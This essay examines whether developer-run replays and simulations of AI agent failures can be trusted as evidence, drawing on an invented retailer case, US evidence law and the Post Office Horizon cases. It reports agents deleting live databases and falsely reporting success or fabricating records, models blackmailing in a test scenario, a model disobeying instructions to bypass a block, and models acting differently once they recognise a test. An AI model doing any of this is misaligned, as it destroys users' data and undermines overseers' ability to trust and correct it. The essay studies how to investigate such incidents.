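# When developer-run simulations of AI failures can be trusted as evidence about what happened

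## What a replay, a simulation and a reconstruction can each show

After an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, investigators often run it again to establish what it did and why. They may use the original inputs, altered inputs, or an artificial copy of the setting in which it failed. The developer (the company that built or deployed the system) is usually best placed to do this because it holds the logs, the model and the test environment, but it also has an interest in the result. Auditors and courts therefore need ways to judge how far a run supports the developer's account, which depends largely on the kind of run.

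In an invented case, a small retailer asks an AI agent to clear old test entries out of its order database and to leave live customer data alone. At its thirty-first step, the agent issues a command that deletes the live database, and it then reports a successful clean-up. The retailer blames the agent. The agent's developer points to a configuration file in which the retailer had labelled the live database "staging", the usual word for a test copy.

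AI Investigations, a website of open resources for people who examine AI incidents, lists a real case from July 2025 in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes, wrongly stated that a rollback was impossible, and fabricated records. The site lists no published investigation of the incident.

### How a language model agent acts

An agent of this kind is a language model joined to ordinary software. The model's input, called the context, is one long text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the events of the session so far. The model uses it to compute a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software draws one fragment at random using those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw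 favours the most likely fragments. Because the draw is random, two runs from an identical context can diverge after a few words.

Some of the text is a tool call, such as a database command. The program around the model, known as scaffolding, runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in what is called a chain of thought. Any of these parts can be faulty. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because the scaffolding did not show it all the error messages.

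### Four claims in one account

The developer might tell the retailer that the agent deleted the database because the label misled it, that a correct label would have prevented this, and that it will not happen again after the update. These are claims about what the system did, why it did it, what would have happened under other conditions, and how likely a repeat is.

One of these can easily be established without the others. The deletion can be certain even if the reason for it is still unsettled. A prompt asking the retailer to confirm destructive commands might have prevented the deletion whatever the reason was. An update that fixes this one path to a deletion may leave many others.

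### The incident record

Only the incident record bears directly on what happened. It consists of whatever somebody saved at the time, which here means the transcript, the database command and the reply to it, the model version, the settings and the state of the files. Ezell and colleagues would add the random seeds and the state of each tool before, during and after its use. An investigator adds nothing to the record but does choose which parts to read and which to publish, and that choice can matter a good deal.

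The gaps in records follow a pattern. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the processors' working memory disappear first. The full context that the model received is usually lost when the request ends, unless the serving software logged it. Document stores survive but keep changing. The model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its training data last longest and normally stay with the developer.

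*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) points out that ordinary traces of agent runs sit in databases where an administrator can change an entry without detection. Its review of the documentation of eleven tracing tools found no cryptographic protection in any of them. The paper's system, also called NovaFabric, seals each record with a digital signature, a trusted timestamp and an append-only log, so that later changes can be detected. The seal cannot show that the record was true to begin with, because whoever holds the signing key can sign a false one and no later check will catch it. In the retailer's case, the key holder would probably work for the developer.

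### Replay and resampling

A replay reruns all or part of the system on the recorded inputs from the incident. Its value as evidence depends on which parts it reruns.

In one kind of replay, the model does not run. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores each model response under a fingerprint of the request and serves it from storage during a later replay. The result is identical every time because the responses come from the log, although the model itself might well have answered differently. Such a replay can confirm that the transcript is consistent and that the scaffolding turned the model's text into the commands in the log, but it is not evidence about the model's tendencies. A replay can also fail to finish. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili replayed ten scenarios from stored model responses, none called a live model, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran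 to completion, because the system did not yet substitute stored tool responses.

In the other version, a live model receives the recorded inputs and writes new text. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a re-run on recorded tool outputs from a re-run against live systems, which gives different results because conditions have changed since the original run. Recorded outputs avoid that problem only while the model makes the same tool calls as before. If the retailer's agent opens a file it didn't open the first time, the transcript holds no content for that file, and the investigator has to find or invent some. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, suggests that another language model could simulate the missing results. The post treats a saved transcript and snapshots of the file system as the minimum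 needed to attempt a re-run. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the original model may also be unavailable, because a provider can silently update or retire it between the incident and the investigation.

An investigator can learn very little from a single re-run, because each output is a random draw. Resampling means restarting the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript and counting how often it does the same thing. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with a fictional scenario in which models blackmail a company employee. They took 20 blackmail transcripts from each of four models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence of reasoning.

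Restarting the agent many times from the same point estimates how often it fails there. If 200 restarts from just before its thirty-first step produce twelve deletions, or 6 percent, then the model sometimes makes this deletion in this context, but the log is still needed to establish whether it did so during the incident. A failure to reproduce the deletion does not contradict a log that records one, because even after 100 restarts without a deletion, a true rate of almost 3 percent is compatible with the data at the usual 95 percent level.

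Nor is 6 percent the chance of a repeat. The overall probability of a deletion in a session is a sum over all the contexts c that sessions can reach:

P(deletion) = Σ P(c) × P(deletion | c)

Resampling estimates the last factor for one context. P(c), the share of sessions that reach such a context, has to come from deployment logs. If one session in 10,000 reaches it, the retailer's context accounts for about six deletions per million sessions, and other contexts may add more.

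### Counterfactual simulation

A counterfactual simulation changes one feature of the incident and keeps the rest, to estimate what would have happened without that feature. For example, the developer might correct a wrong label and let the agent continue from the same point. The developer supplies both the change and any of its consequences that the log does not cover.

Such a run needs a control, and Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, show how large the error can be without one. They worked with agents that had failed tasks in a simulated back office of an online shop. Their software restores the exact state before a chosen step, checks that every earlier observation comes back byte for byte, replaces one action and lets the same agent carry on five times. It then does the same with the original action left in place, as a placebo:

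effect = success rate after the changed action − success rate after the original action

When the software restarted failed runs at randomly chosen steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. Without this placebo test, an investigator who had changed something would have credited the change for those recoveries. In one case, the agent succeeded in none of five retries with a correction proposed by an AI model, but in three of five without it.

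Even when a change prevents a failure, it doesn't prove what caused the failure. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the company's policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. A correction at either step can make the run succeed. The same is true in the retailer's dispute. The developer corrects the label, sees no deletions and blames the retailer. If the retailer had access to the system, it could leave the label unchanged, add a confirmation prompt, see no deletions and blame the developer. Both experiments would be sound. Which party's omission looks like the cause depends on which feature the investigator chooses to change, and at present the party with access makes that choice.

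The way a developer edits a model's reasoning also affects the result. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into the models' reasoning to discourage blackmail, and these had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some conditions they stopped the blackmail entirely. So if a developer pastes in a clumsy edit and reports no effect, the result may only reflect how the edit was written.

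### The question of why

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* states that "behavior underdetermines motivation". The post defines a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. The retailer's log is consistent with both misalignment and a mistake.

The chain of thought is more useful for suggesting hypotheses about why a model acted than for settling the question. In the blackmail transcripts, sentences about the model's own survival seem to state its motive. When Macar and colleagues removed those sentences and kept them from reappearing later in the text, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence. Questioning the agent afterwards is not conclusive either, and AI Investigations advises investigators to treat the agent's answers as "artifacts,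 not testimony".

Better evidence comes from a series of counterfactual runs that each test a prediction. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes one such series with Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model that had to commit a small change to a software library but was blocked by many existing errors. In 13 percent of runs, it disobeyed its instructions and worked around the block. If the model was avoiding work, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it also knew that the developer would disapprove, it should have steered reviewers away from its changes when it had the chance, but it never did. The post concludes that the model really was avoiding work and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment. It concedes that the second result could mislead, for instance if the model had recognised that it was being tested.

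The same post lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that proved to have a benign explanation when examined more closely. "It was a mistake" is therefore quite often the right answer, but because it is also the answer a developer would like to give, there is reason to want to see the runs behind it.

### Sandbox reconstruction, verification and validation

When the record is too incomplete for a replay, an investigator can build a sandbox reconstruction, an artificial environment that resembles the incident, and let the system act in it from the beginning. At best, the model version, settings and instructions match those in the incident. The investigator makes up the rest, including the database, the files, the misleading label and the replies of other services. A deletion in the sandbox shows that the agent can make such a deletion in that kind of environment. By running many varied sandboxes,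 the investigator can also begin to estimate how likely a repeat is, provided the variations resemble real use.

A simulated environment may lack the one detail that mattered. The model may also behave differently because it thinks the environment is a test, which can produce too many failures as well as too few. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that researchers found Google's Gemini models often treated test environments as puzzles or as simulations without consequences, and sometimes took the forbidden action because they had worked out that the test was about it.

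Engineers who rely on simulations call the two relevant checks verification and validation. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines verification as checking whether a simulation complies with its own specifications. In the retailer's sandbox, that means checking that the imitation database accepts and rejects commands as its designers intended. Validation means checking how accurately the simulation represents the real world for its intended use. Here the investigator would compare the agent's behaviour in the sandbox with logs of real sessions. A simulation can pass verification but fail validation if its designers specified the wrong thing.

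A NASA handbook (2026) warns that people who validate a simulation before verifying it may blame the design for a programming error, or declare a model valid while it still contains errors. Validation also applies only to the range of inputs over which the simulation's results have compared well with real data, called the domain of validation. A sandbox that matches real five-minute sessions on small tables has not been validated for a forty-minute session on a live order book. NASA uses a separate term, calibration, for adjusting a model to improve agreement. A developer who adjusts the sandbox until the agent deletes the database has calibrated it, and it will then reproduce the deletion whether or not it otherwise resembles the incident.

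### Who decides, and who holds the evidence

An auditor decides whether a developer's account and safeguards meet a standard. Auditors can say how confident they are, ask for more runs and return after the next update, and they care most about whether the failure will recur. A court decides a dispute about harm that has already happened. It first rules on whether to admit the simulation (American courts, for example, ask whether an experiment's conditions were substantially similar to those of the event), and then on whether the facts meet the standard of proof and who is liable. It mostly needs to know what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so a well-made estimate of recurrence that satisfies an auditor could be nearly useless to a judge.

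Both depend heavily on the developer, and there are good reasons to want the developer's own experiments, because an outsider's independence does not make up for having less access. In a hypothetical case from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can inspect the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant has logs and prompts, and reaches medium confidence. The regulator sees only inputs and outputs, learns that the model has since changed, and cannot tell whether the fault was in the model or in the input it received.

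In that example, however, the provider reports a finding against itself, and nothing in the method ensures that a real provider would. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have complete documentation of and access to their systems, but "poor incentives" to share some of what they find. Even with that access, a developer may not be able to explain a failure. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could offer only a hypothesis about which of its changes had combined to cause it. The retailer has a copy of the configuration file and possibly a backup, and must rely on the developer's account for everything else.

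## American courts, from Perma Research v. Singer to proposed Rule 707

Fifty years ago, in a dispute over a car brake, American judges faced a problem much like the retailer's. One side relied on a computer simulation, refused to show its opponent the program, and won a judgment of more than $5 million.

Perma Research, an inventor's company, won its case against Singer, the sewing-machine manufacturer. In December 1964 Perma had assigned Singer its patents on an anti-skid device for cars. Singer gave up on the device about a year later, and Perma sued. Clark (1976), in *Perma Research & Development v. the Singer Company*, wrote for the majority of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, that the contract had obliged Singer to use its best efforts to perfect the device. Nobody had finished that work, so Perma had to prove that the device would have worked if Singer had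 carried on.

Perma's proof came from two experts. One programmed a computer to calculate a series of stops by a 1968 Thunderbird fitted with a hypothetical anti-skid device. The other used those results to conclude that the device could be made to work. Neither had tested the real device or seen it in operation. When Singer's lawyers asked how the program worked, the expert who wrote it refused to explain, calling it his "private work product". The lawyers offered to keep the information confidential, but the trial judge, who sat without a jury, did not require him to answer.

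The majority dealt with the simulation in one paragraph. Clark wrote that it might have been better practice for opposing counsel to arrange to receive the underlying data and theorems before trial, to save time in court and protect any trade secrets. But he concluded that the trial judge had acted within his discretion and that Singer had not shown that it lacked an adequate basis for cross-examining the experts. The majority also had an internal Singer report from August 1965, which estimated that the company could overcome the device's main safety problem for about $30,000.

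Judge Ellsworth Van Graafeiland dissented. He thought the case rested almost entirely on the simulation, and he was not prepared to treat a computer's output as "the equivalent of Holy Writ". The program left out several factors, including engine stalls, loose play in the gears and friction in the governor. It calculated only stopping distances, so it had no bearing on whether the device would fail safely. Experts on both sides had agreed that engineers normally check a simulated device against a prototype, but Perma had built none, so the simulation had no validation in the modern sense.

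Van Graafeiland would also have barred any witness from reporting a simulation's results unless the other side had the program early enough to test it before trial. In a footnote, he pointed out that Singer could hardly identify errors in a program it had never seen. The majority has no good answer to this. If the opponent must first show that secrecy harmed its cross-examination, a party can make its simulation harder to challenge by disclosing less about it.

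The dissent also distinguished the computer records a business keeps every day from output produced for a lawsuit. A company relies on its daily records, which gives it a reason to keep them accurate. An agent's session log is a record of this kind, although whoever keeps it may still be able to alter it. A replay that the developer runs after the complaint arrives is output produced for a lawsuit.

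### The retailer's case in court

Suppose the retailer sues, and the developer's 200 restarts from just before the thirty-first step produced twelve deletions. The developer then changes the database's label from "staging" to "production", restarts the agent another 200 times, and gets no deletions. It uses the same model version as in the incident but has to rebuild the database from the previous night's backup. The developer keeps the code around the model secret. Its expert proposes to testify that the retailer's label caused the deletion.

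In *Commercial Union v. Boston Edison* (1992), a dispute over charges for steam, the highest court of Massachusetts adopted a test for such evidence that is much closer to the *Perma* dissent than to the majority. A party that offers a computer simulation must show that:

1. the computer was working properly;
2. the inputs and underlying equations were sufficiently complete and accurate, and the other side received them so that it could challenge them;
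3. the relevant scientists generally accept the program.

The developer could easily show that its computers worked, but this would prove little, since a working computer can run a badly designed experiment. Disclosure would be harder, because a language model has billions of weights, and a printout of them would be useless to the retailer, whereas an engineer could read and dispute the steam model's equations. Equivalent disclosure would have to include the full context, the settings, the surrounding code and probably a chance to run the model. To show general acceptance, the developer could cite published work that uses resampling, but that work is recent and doesn't establish that researchers accept the technique for assigning blame after an accident. Massachusetts has since relaxed the general acceptance requirement and lets a party prove reliability in other ways.

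### Illustration or simulation

Some computer displays can be shown in court without passing such a test. In *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006), a former police officer had shot his wife and claimed self-defence. Prosecutors played a computer animation of the shooting based on the opinions of their pathologist and reconstruction expert. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld its use, treating the animation much like a drawing. The prosecution had to show that it was relevant, that it fairly and accurately depicted the testimony, and that its value outweighed any unfair prejudice. The court distinguished this from a simulation, in which a program applies scientific principles to data and generates its own conclusion. A simulation has to satisfy the rules for scientific evidence.

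Federal Rule of Evidence 107, in force since December 2024, governs illustrations in federal courts. A judge may allow an illustration unless dangers such as unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweigh its usefulness. Illustrations are not evidence, and jurors may not have them during deliberations unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause.

A video that steps through the retailer's session log is an illustration, because every command in it comes from the log. A replay that serves the model's stored responses is close to an illustration, since no model runs. If a live model writes new text, the developer is running a simulation and offering its results as proof.

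An illustration can still present a disputed conclusion as fact. If the developer's video shows a thought bubble above the agent with the words "this is only a test copy", it gives a reason for the agent's action that the log does not establish.

### Substantial similarity

Courts had a rule for physical experiments long before computers. A party that re-enacts an event to show how it happened must reproduce the conditions that matter, though not every condition. Three appeals over tests by General Motors show how much applying this rule depends on the details of the test.

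In *Szeliga v. General Motors* (1984), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, allowed the company's films of its own tests as evidence. The tests differed from the accident, but the court held that the differences affected how much the films proved and did not require the judge to exclude them.

The company lost on this point in *Gladhill v. General Motors* (1984), before the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Virginia. A driver had lost control of a Chevrolet Citation at night, going downhill into a curve. The company's film showed an experienced driver braking a similar car in daylight on a flat surface, so it did not show how the car would brake on that road. The court held that the trial judge should have excluded the film.

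Parties often try to avoid the requirement by arguing that a test only demonstrates a general principle, for which the conditions need not match so closely. General Motors argued this in *Fusco v. General Motors* (1993), where a driver blamed her crash on a broken steering part. The company offered films of the same model of car on a test track with that part deliberately disconnected. The First Circuit upheld the judge's decision to exclude the films because they looked so much like the accident that jurors could easily have taken them for a re-creation.

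The AI developer's replay uses the same model and the same text up to the same step, so it reproduces the incident more closely than a car manufacturer can reproduce a driver's behavior. Its weak point is the rebuilt database. If the agent looked at recent orders before it issued the command, using a backup from the night before could have changed what it saw in the replay. Engineers know that slope and darkness matter in a car test, but nobody can list beforehand all the small differences that will change a language model's output. The developer should therefore vary the backup and show that the deletion rate holds steady.

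The developer could retreat, as General Motors did, and claim only that the replay shows misleading labels can mislead agents. That claim is easier to support, but it doesn't show what the label did in the retailer's session. If the developer plays the jury one run out of 400, the clip will still look exactly like the incident.

### Rule 702 and the reliability of experts

The main obstacle for the developer's expert in federal court is Rule 702. Under the version in force since December 2023, the side calling an expert must show the judge that four conditions are more likely than not met.

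| Condition in Rule 702 | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| (a) The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact. | Jurors cannot tell from one transcript how often an agent would do the same thing again. This should be easy. |
| (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data. | The log is complete up to the thirty-first step, the backup resembles the live database, and the 400 runs are not a selection from a larger number. |
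| (c) The testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods. | Restarting a model from a recorded context gives a fair picture of how it behaves in real sessions. |
| (d) The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. | The two sets of runs differed only in the label, and the expert claims no more than they support. |

Judges still use *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) to assess the reliability of methods. In that case, two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court gave judges a flexible list of factors to consider: whether the theory or technique can be tested and has been; whether it has been peer reviewed and published; its known or potential error rate; whether standards control its use; and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court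 extended judges' duty to check reliability to testimony from engineers and other technical experts.

The developer's method is testable, because anyone with access could compare the deletion rate in replays with the rate in live sessions. The retailer should ask whether the developer has done so. Peer-reviewed papers on resampling would help the developer somewhat, but its own code has probably had no outside review. There is also no agreed standard yet for how many restarts to run, where to start them or which settings to hold fixed.

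The error rate could mislead a court. Twelve deletions in 200 runs are consistent with a true rate of roughly 3 to 10 percent, and no deletions in 200 runs with a rate of up to about 1.5 percent. The expert can present these ranges confidently, but they account only for chance variation between runs. The relevant error rate is how often this kind of simulation blames the wrong cause, which nobody has measured.

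In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed his exposure to industrial chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". An expert's word that the data support the conclusion is not enough. The Court also held that appeals courts should defer to trial judges on these rulings, so judges can rule differently on similar evidence.

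The testimony of the developer's expert has such a gap. The runs support the statement that, from this point in this session, the agent deleted the database more often with the wrong label than with the right one. The expert wants to say that the retailer's label caused the loss, but the developer never tested whether a confirmation prompt would also have prevented it. A careful judge could admit the narrower statement and exclude the broader one.

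#### Research done for a lawsuit

The Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which ruled against the families again in 1995. In the opinion, Judge Alex Kozinski gave great weight to an additional factor: whether experts had formed their opinions in research independent of the litigation or expressly to testify. This factor bears directly on replays by developers. Independent research is more credible because the researcher had no lawsuit to win. Experts without it need other objective support, such as peer review. Failing that, they must explain exactly how they reached their conclusions and point to an outside source, such as a published article, showing that they followed an accepted method.

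If the developer ran its 400 replays after the retailer sued, it has no independent research to rely on. Its position would be stronger if it had run them during a routine review in the week after the deletion, with the tools it uses every day to test its agents. Even then, the distinction between independent research and work done for litigation does not fit well, because a company that has just destroyed a customer's data starts thinking about liability immediately, even if no lawyer has contacted it.

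The developer can reasonably reply that Kozinski made an exception for fields such as fingerprint and DNA analysis, which largely exist to serve the courts. A replay of a particular incident is similar, since nobody would run it if the incident had not happened. But if replays are a forensic discipline, courts can fairly expect what they increasingly demand of other forensic disciplines, including written protocols and tests of the method's error rate.

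### Admissibility and weight

All these rules concern admissibility, which is the judge's decision whether the jury may hear the evidence. The jury then decides the evidence's weight, or how far to believe it. Admitting a developer's replay doesn't prove that the replay is accurate, and the retailer can still challenge it through cross-examination and its own experts. In a trial without a jury, such as *Perma*, the judge makes both decisions, so the distinction matters less.

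Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the 2023 amendment wrote the "more likely than not" standard into Rule 702 because many courts had wrongly treated the rule's requirements as questions of weight for the jury. Under the amended text, a judge who doubts that a method is reliable should not leave that question to the jury.

When a court leaves a weakness in the evidence to the jury, it assumes that the opponent can find and explain it. That was a fair assumption with the General Motors films, since anybody could see that the sun was shining. But the retailer cannot tell from a developer's replay whether the developer discarded 50 earlier runs or changed a setting in the secret code. Modern rules on expert disclosure would make a refusal as complete as the one in *Perma* hard to sustain, but getting the expert's data is still not the same as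 getting access to the system.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 regulates the testimony of witnesses. In 2023 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, began to study how courts should treat AI output that a party offers without an expert witness to support it.

Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because the witness offers no expert opinion. The hearsay rule probably does not help either, because its remedy for an unreliable statement is to cross-examine whoever made it, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

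The committee responded by drafting a new Rule 707. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains that the draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. Such evidence would have to meet conditions (a) to (d) of Rule 702. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

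#### When the rule would apply

Rule 707 would hardly matter in the retailer's case, because the developer has an expert. Furman states that Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. The expert's opinion about the label depends on the 400 runs, so the judge has to examine them as part of the expert's facts and methods, even if the expert says that the computer did the work. The same is true of a simulation without AI, such as the one in *Perma*.

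Rule 707 would apply to a different kind of evidence. The developer might feed the session log to an AI tool for diagnosing incidents, receive a report naming the label as the root cause, and have an office manager who cannot explain the tool present the report in court. The report would be expert opinion if it came from a human engineer, so the rule would cover it. The rule would probably not cover the session log itself if the developer offered it only to show which commands the agent issued, because a person who had watched those commands appear could describe them without being an expert.

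#### The comments

The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Supporters argued that the gap was real. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, reasoning in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often functions like expert testimony. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents from an AI tool's inferences about who was connected to whom. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that under current law a judge could admit such inferences through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny.

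Some opponents thought the problem did not exist. A witness in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) thought a party was unlikely to risk offering AI output without an expert. The Justice Department took a similar view and preferred no Rule 707. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

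Others feared that the rule would make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, supported its aims but argued that its wording would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A rule that sets out how to get AI output admitted without an expert can seem to encourage parties not to use one. Most commenters also found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

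#### The May 2026 decision

On May 7, 2026, the committee considered three revised versions. One would have required an expert to establish that the AI output was reliable, and another would have required the expert at trial as well. Members preferred a compromise. It would ordinarily require a party to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof, such as convincing validation studies, in exceptional circumstances. This version also covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated evidence", drops the exception for simple instruments and requires reasonable notice to the other side.

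The draft note that accompanies this version is more useful for judging replays than the rule itself. According to Furman, it would have judges consider:

- whether the inputs are good enough to support the output
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
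- whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works.

The note has no legal force, but a judge could ask all of these questions under Rule 702 today, and the retailer's lawyer would be wise to suggest them. The point about access goes further than the *Perma* dissent, in which Van Graafeiland wanted the program handed to the other side but did not mention evaluation by outsiders.

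The changes were large enough to require publishing the rule for comment again. The committee decided not to do that yet, and unanimously agreed to discuss the preferred version with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn.

#### The October 2026 conference

The committee planned to take up Rule 707 together with a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, meaning fabrications made with generative AI. At present, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is genuine. For a developer's incident log, testimony from an engineer who recognises it is usually enough. Under the draft, a retailer with evidence that generative AI had fabricated the log could force the developer to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. The draft would not apply if an employee had edited the log by hand.

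Before the conference, the business-aligned group Lawyers for Civil Justice asked the committee to discuss whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine (*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Even if a judge finds that a system is generally reliable, the jury still doesn't know whether it was right in this case.

The committee met in Boston on October 15. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes that included staff from OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Brinsa concludes that courts will come to depend on the record of how a file was made, which somebody usually owns, as the developer does in the retailer's case.

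Rule 707 has not become law, and its prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, amid worries that it would burden litigators and that AI is hard to define. Before the autumn meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

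## English courts, the Post Office Horizon cases and experiments run for trial

From 1986 to 2000, anyone using a computer-produced document as evidence in an English criminal trial first had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended dropping this requirement in 1997, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by someone typing in wrong data. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. The repeal left courts with the presumption, described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

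The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts the machine. But a defendant who does doubt it has to find a fault in a system that only the other side can examine, much as Singer had to in *Perma*.

### The Horizon prosecutions

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, and branches across Britain were using it by the early 2000s. Self-employed subpostmasters run most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible when the cash in a branch fell short of Horizon's figure. It prosecuted many of them itself, for theft or false accounting. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) puts the number of wrongful convictions in the hundreds.

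One defendant, Seema Misra, ran a branch in Surrey and stood trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. She argued that Horizon might be at fault. The prosecution called Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon for years. He told the jury he had found no sign of a computer problem that would explain the loss. Misra's own expert had only limited access to the system and could do little more than suggest what might have gone wrong. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison.

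About two weeks before the trial, Jenkins had written an internal note about a Horizon bug that could leave a branch's accounts wrong without anyone there noticing. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than Misra had used, but the jury would surely have wanted to know about it. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of and had breached his duty as an expert. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that he had not understood that he had such duties.

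Fujitsu also kept an audit store, which held a fuller record of events at each branch than the subpostmaster could see. Subpostmasters could not query it and depended on the Post Office to request the data, which the Post Office had little reason to do. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. In many of those cases, the Post Office had either never obtained the audit data or never checked it for faults.

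### What the High Court and the inquiry found

The civil case, *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019), went differently because 555 claimants brought it together and could pay for experts. Their expert worked largely from Fujitsu's internal error reports, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. The trial judge's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists the faults and the years in which they affected branches. In the main judgment, Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that its 2010 replacement was only slightly better, and that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts.

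He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, described the practice to the court, and Fujitsu's witnesses had to correct their statements about it. Witnesses for the Post Office relied on what Jenkins had told them, but he did not testify, so the claimants could not cross-examine the person who knew most. A news report archived by News Sniffer quotes the judge's "very grave concerns" about the truth of what Fujitsu employees had told other courts. He referred the matter to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

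The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It dealt mainly with compensation and the harm to subpostmasters and their families, including at least 13 suicides that may have resulted from the scandal. Williams also concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could produce false figures while the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. He left the details of who was responsible to a later volume.

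The Ministry of Justice opened its review of the presumption on 21 January 2025, with a call for evidence limited to criminal cases. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) reports that the ministry wants any reform to cope with the growing use of AI. Probable Futures, a group of academics, replied that the presumption and the rule before it are both outdated because courts now receive uncertain outputs from probabilistic systems. In September 2026 the ministry still listed the call for evidence as closed, the government's usual label before it publishes a response.

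The Horizon cases are only a partial precedent for AI replays, because the evidence was mostly testimony and logs, and no conviction rested on a simulation. They do show that a court can convict innocent people when it assumes a system is reliable, the supplier's engineer vouches for it, and the defendant has to find the fault without access to the system.

The presumption also fits a language model badly, because an agent that draws its words at random may delete a live database while operating exactly as its engineers built it. At most, the presumption could help the developer show that the session log is accurate, and even then the retailer should ask who could edit the log.

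### Notice and repetition in the Patents Court

English judges are much less trusting when one side produces evidence specially for the trial. In patent disputes, companies often run experiments to show, for example, that a rival's product has a property that the patent covers. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 63A* sets out what they must do:

1. The party relying on the experiment serves a notice that states the facts it wants to prove and gives full particulars of the experiment.
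2. Within 21 days, the other side says whether it admits each fact. It may also ask to watch a repetition.
3. If the other side disputes a fact, the first party must ask the court for permission to rely on the experiment.

The court usually gives permission unless the expense is out of proportion to what the experiment could prove, according to Mondaq (2018). The party then repeats the experiment in front of its opponent and relies at trial on the new results instead of those in the notice.

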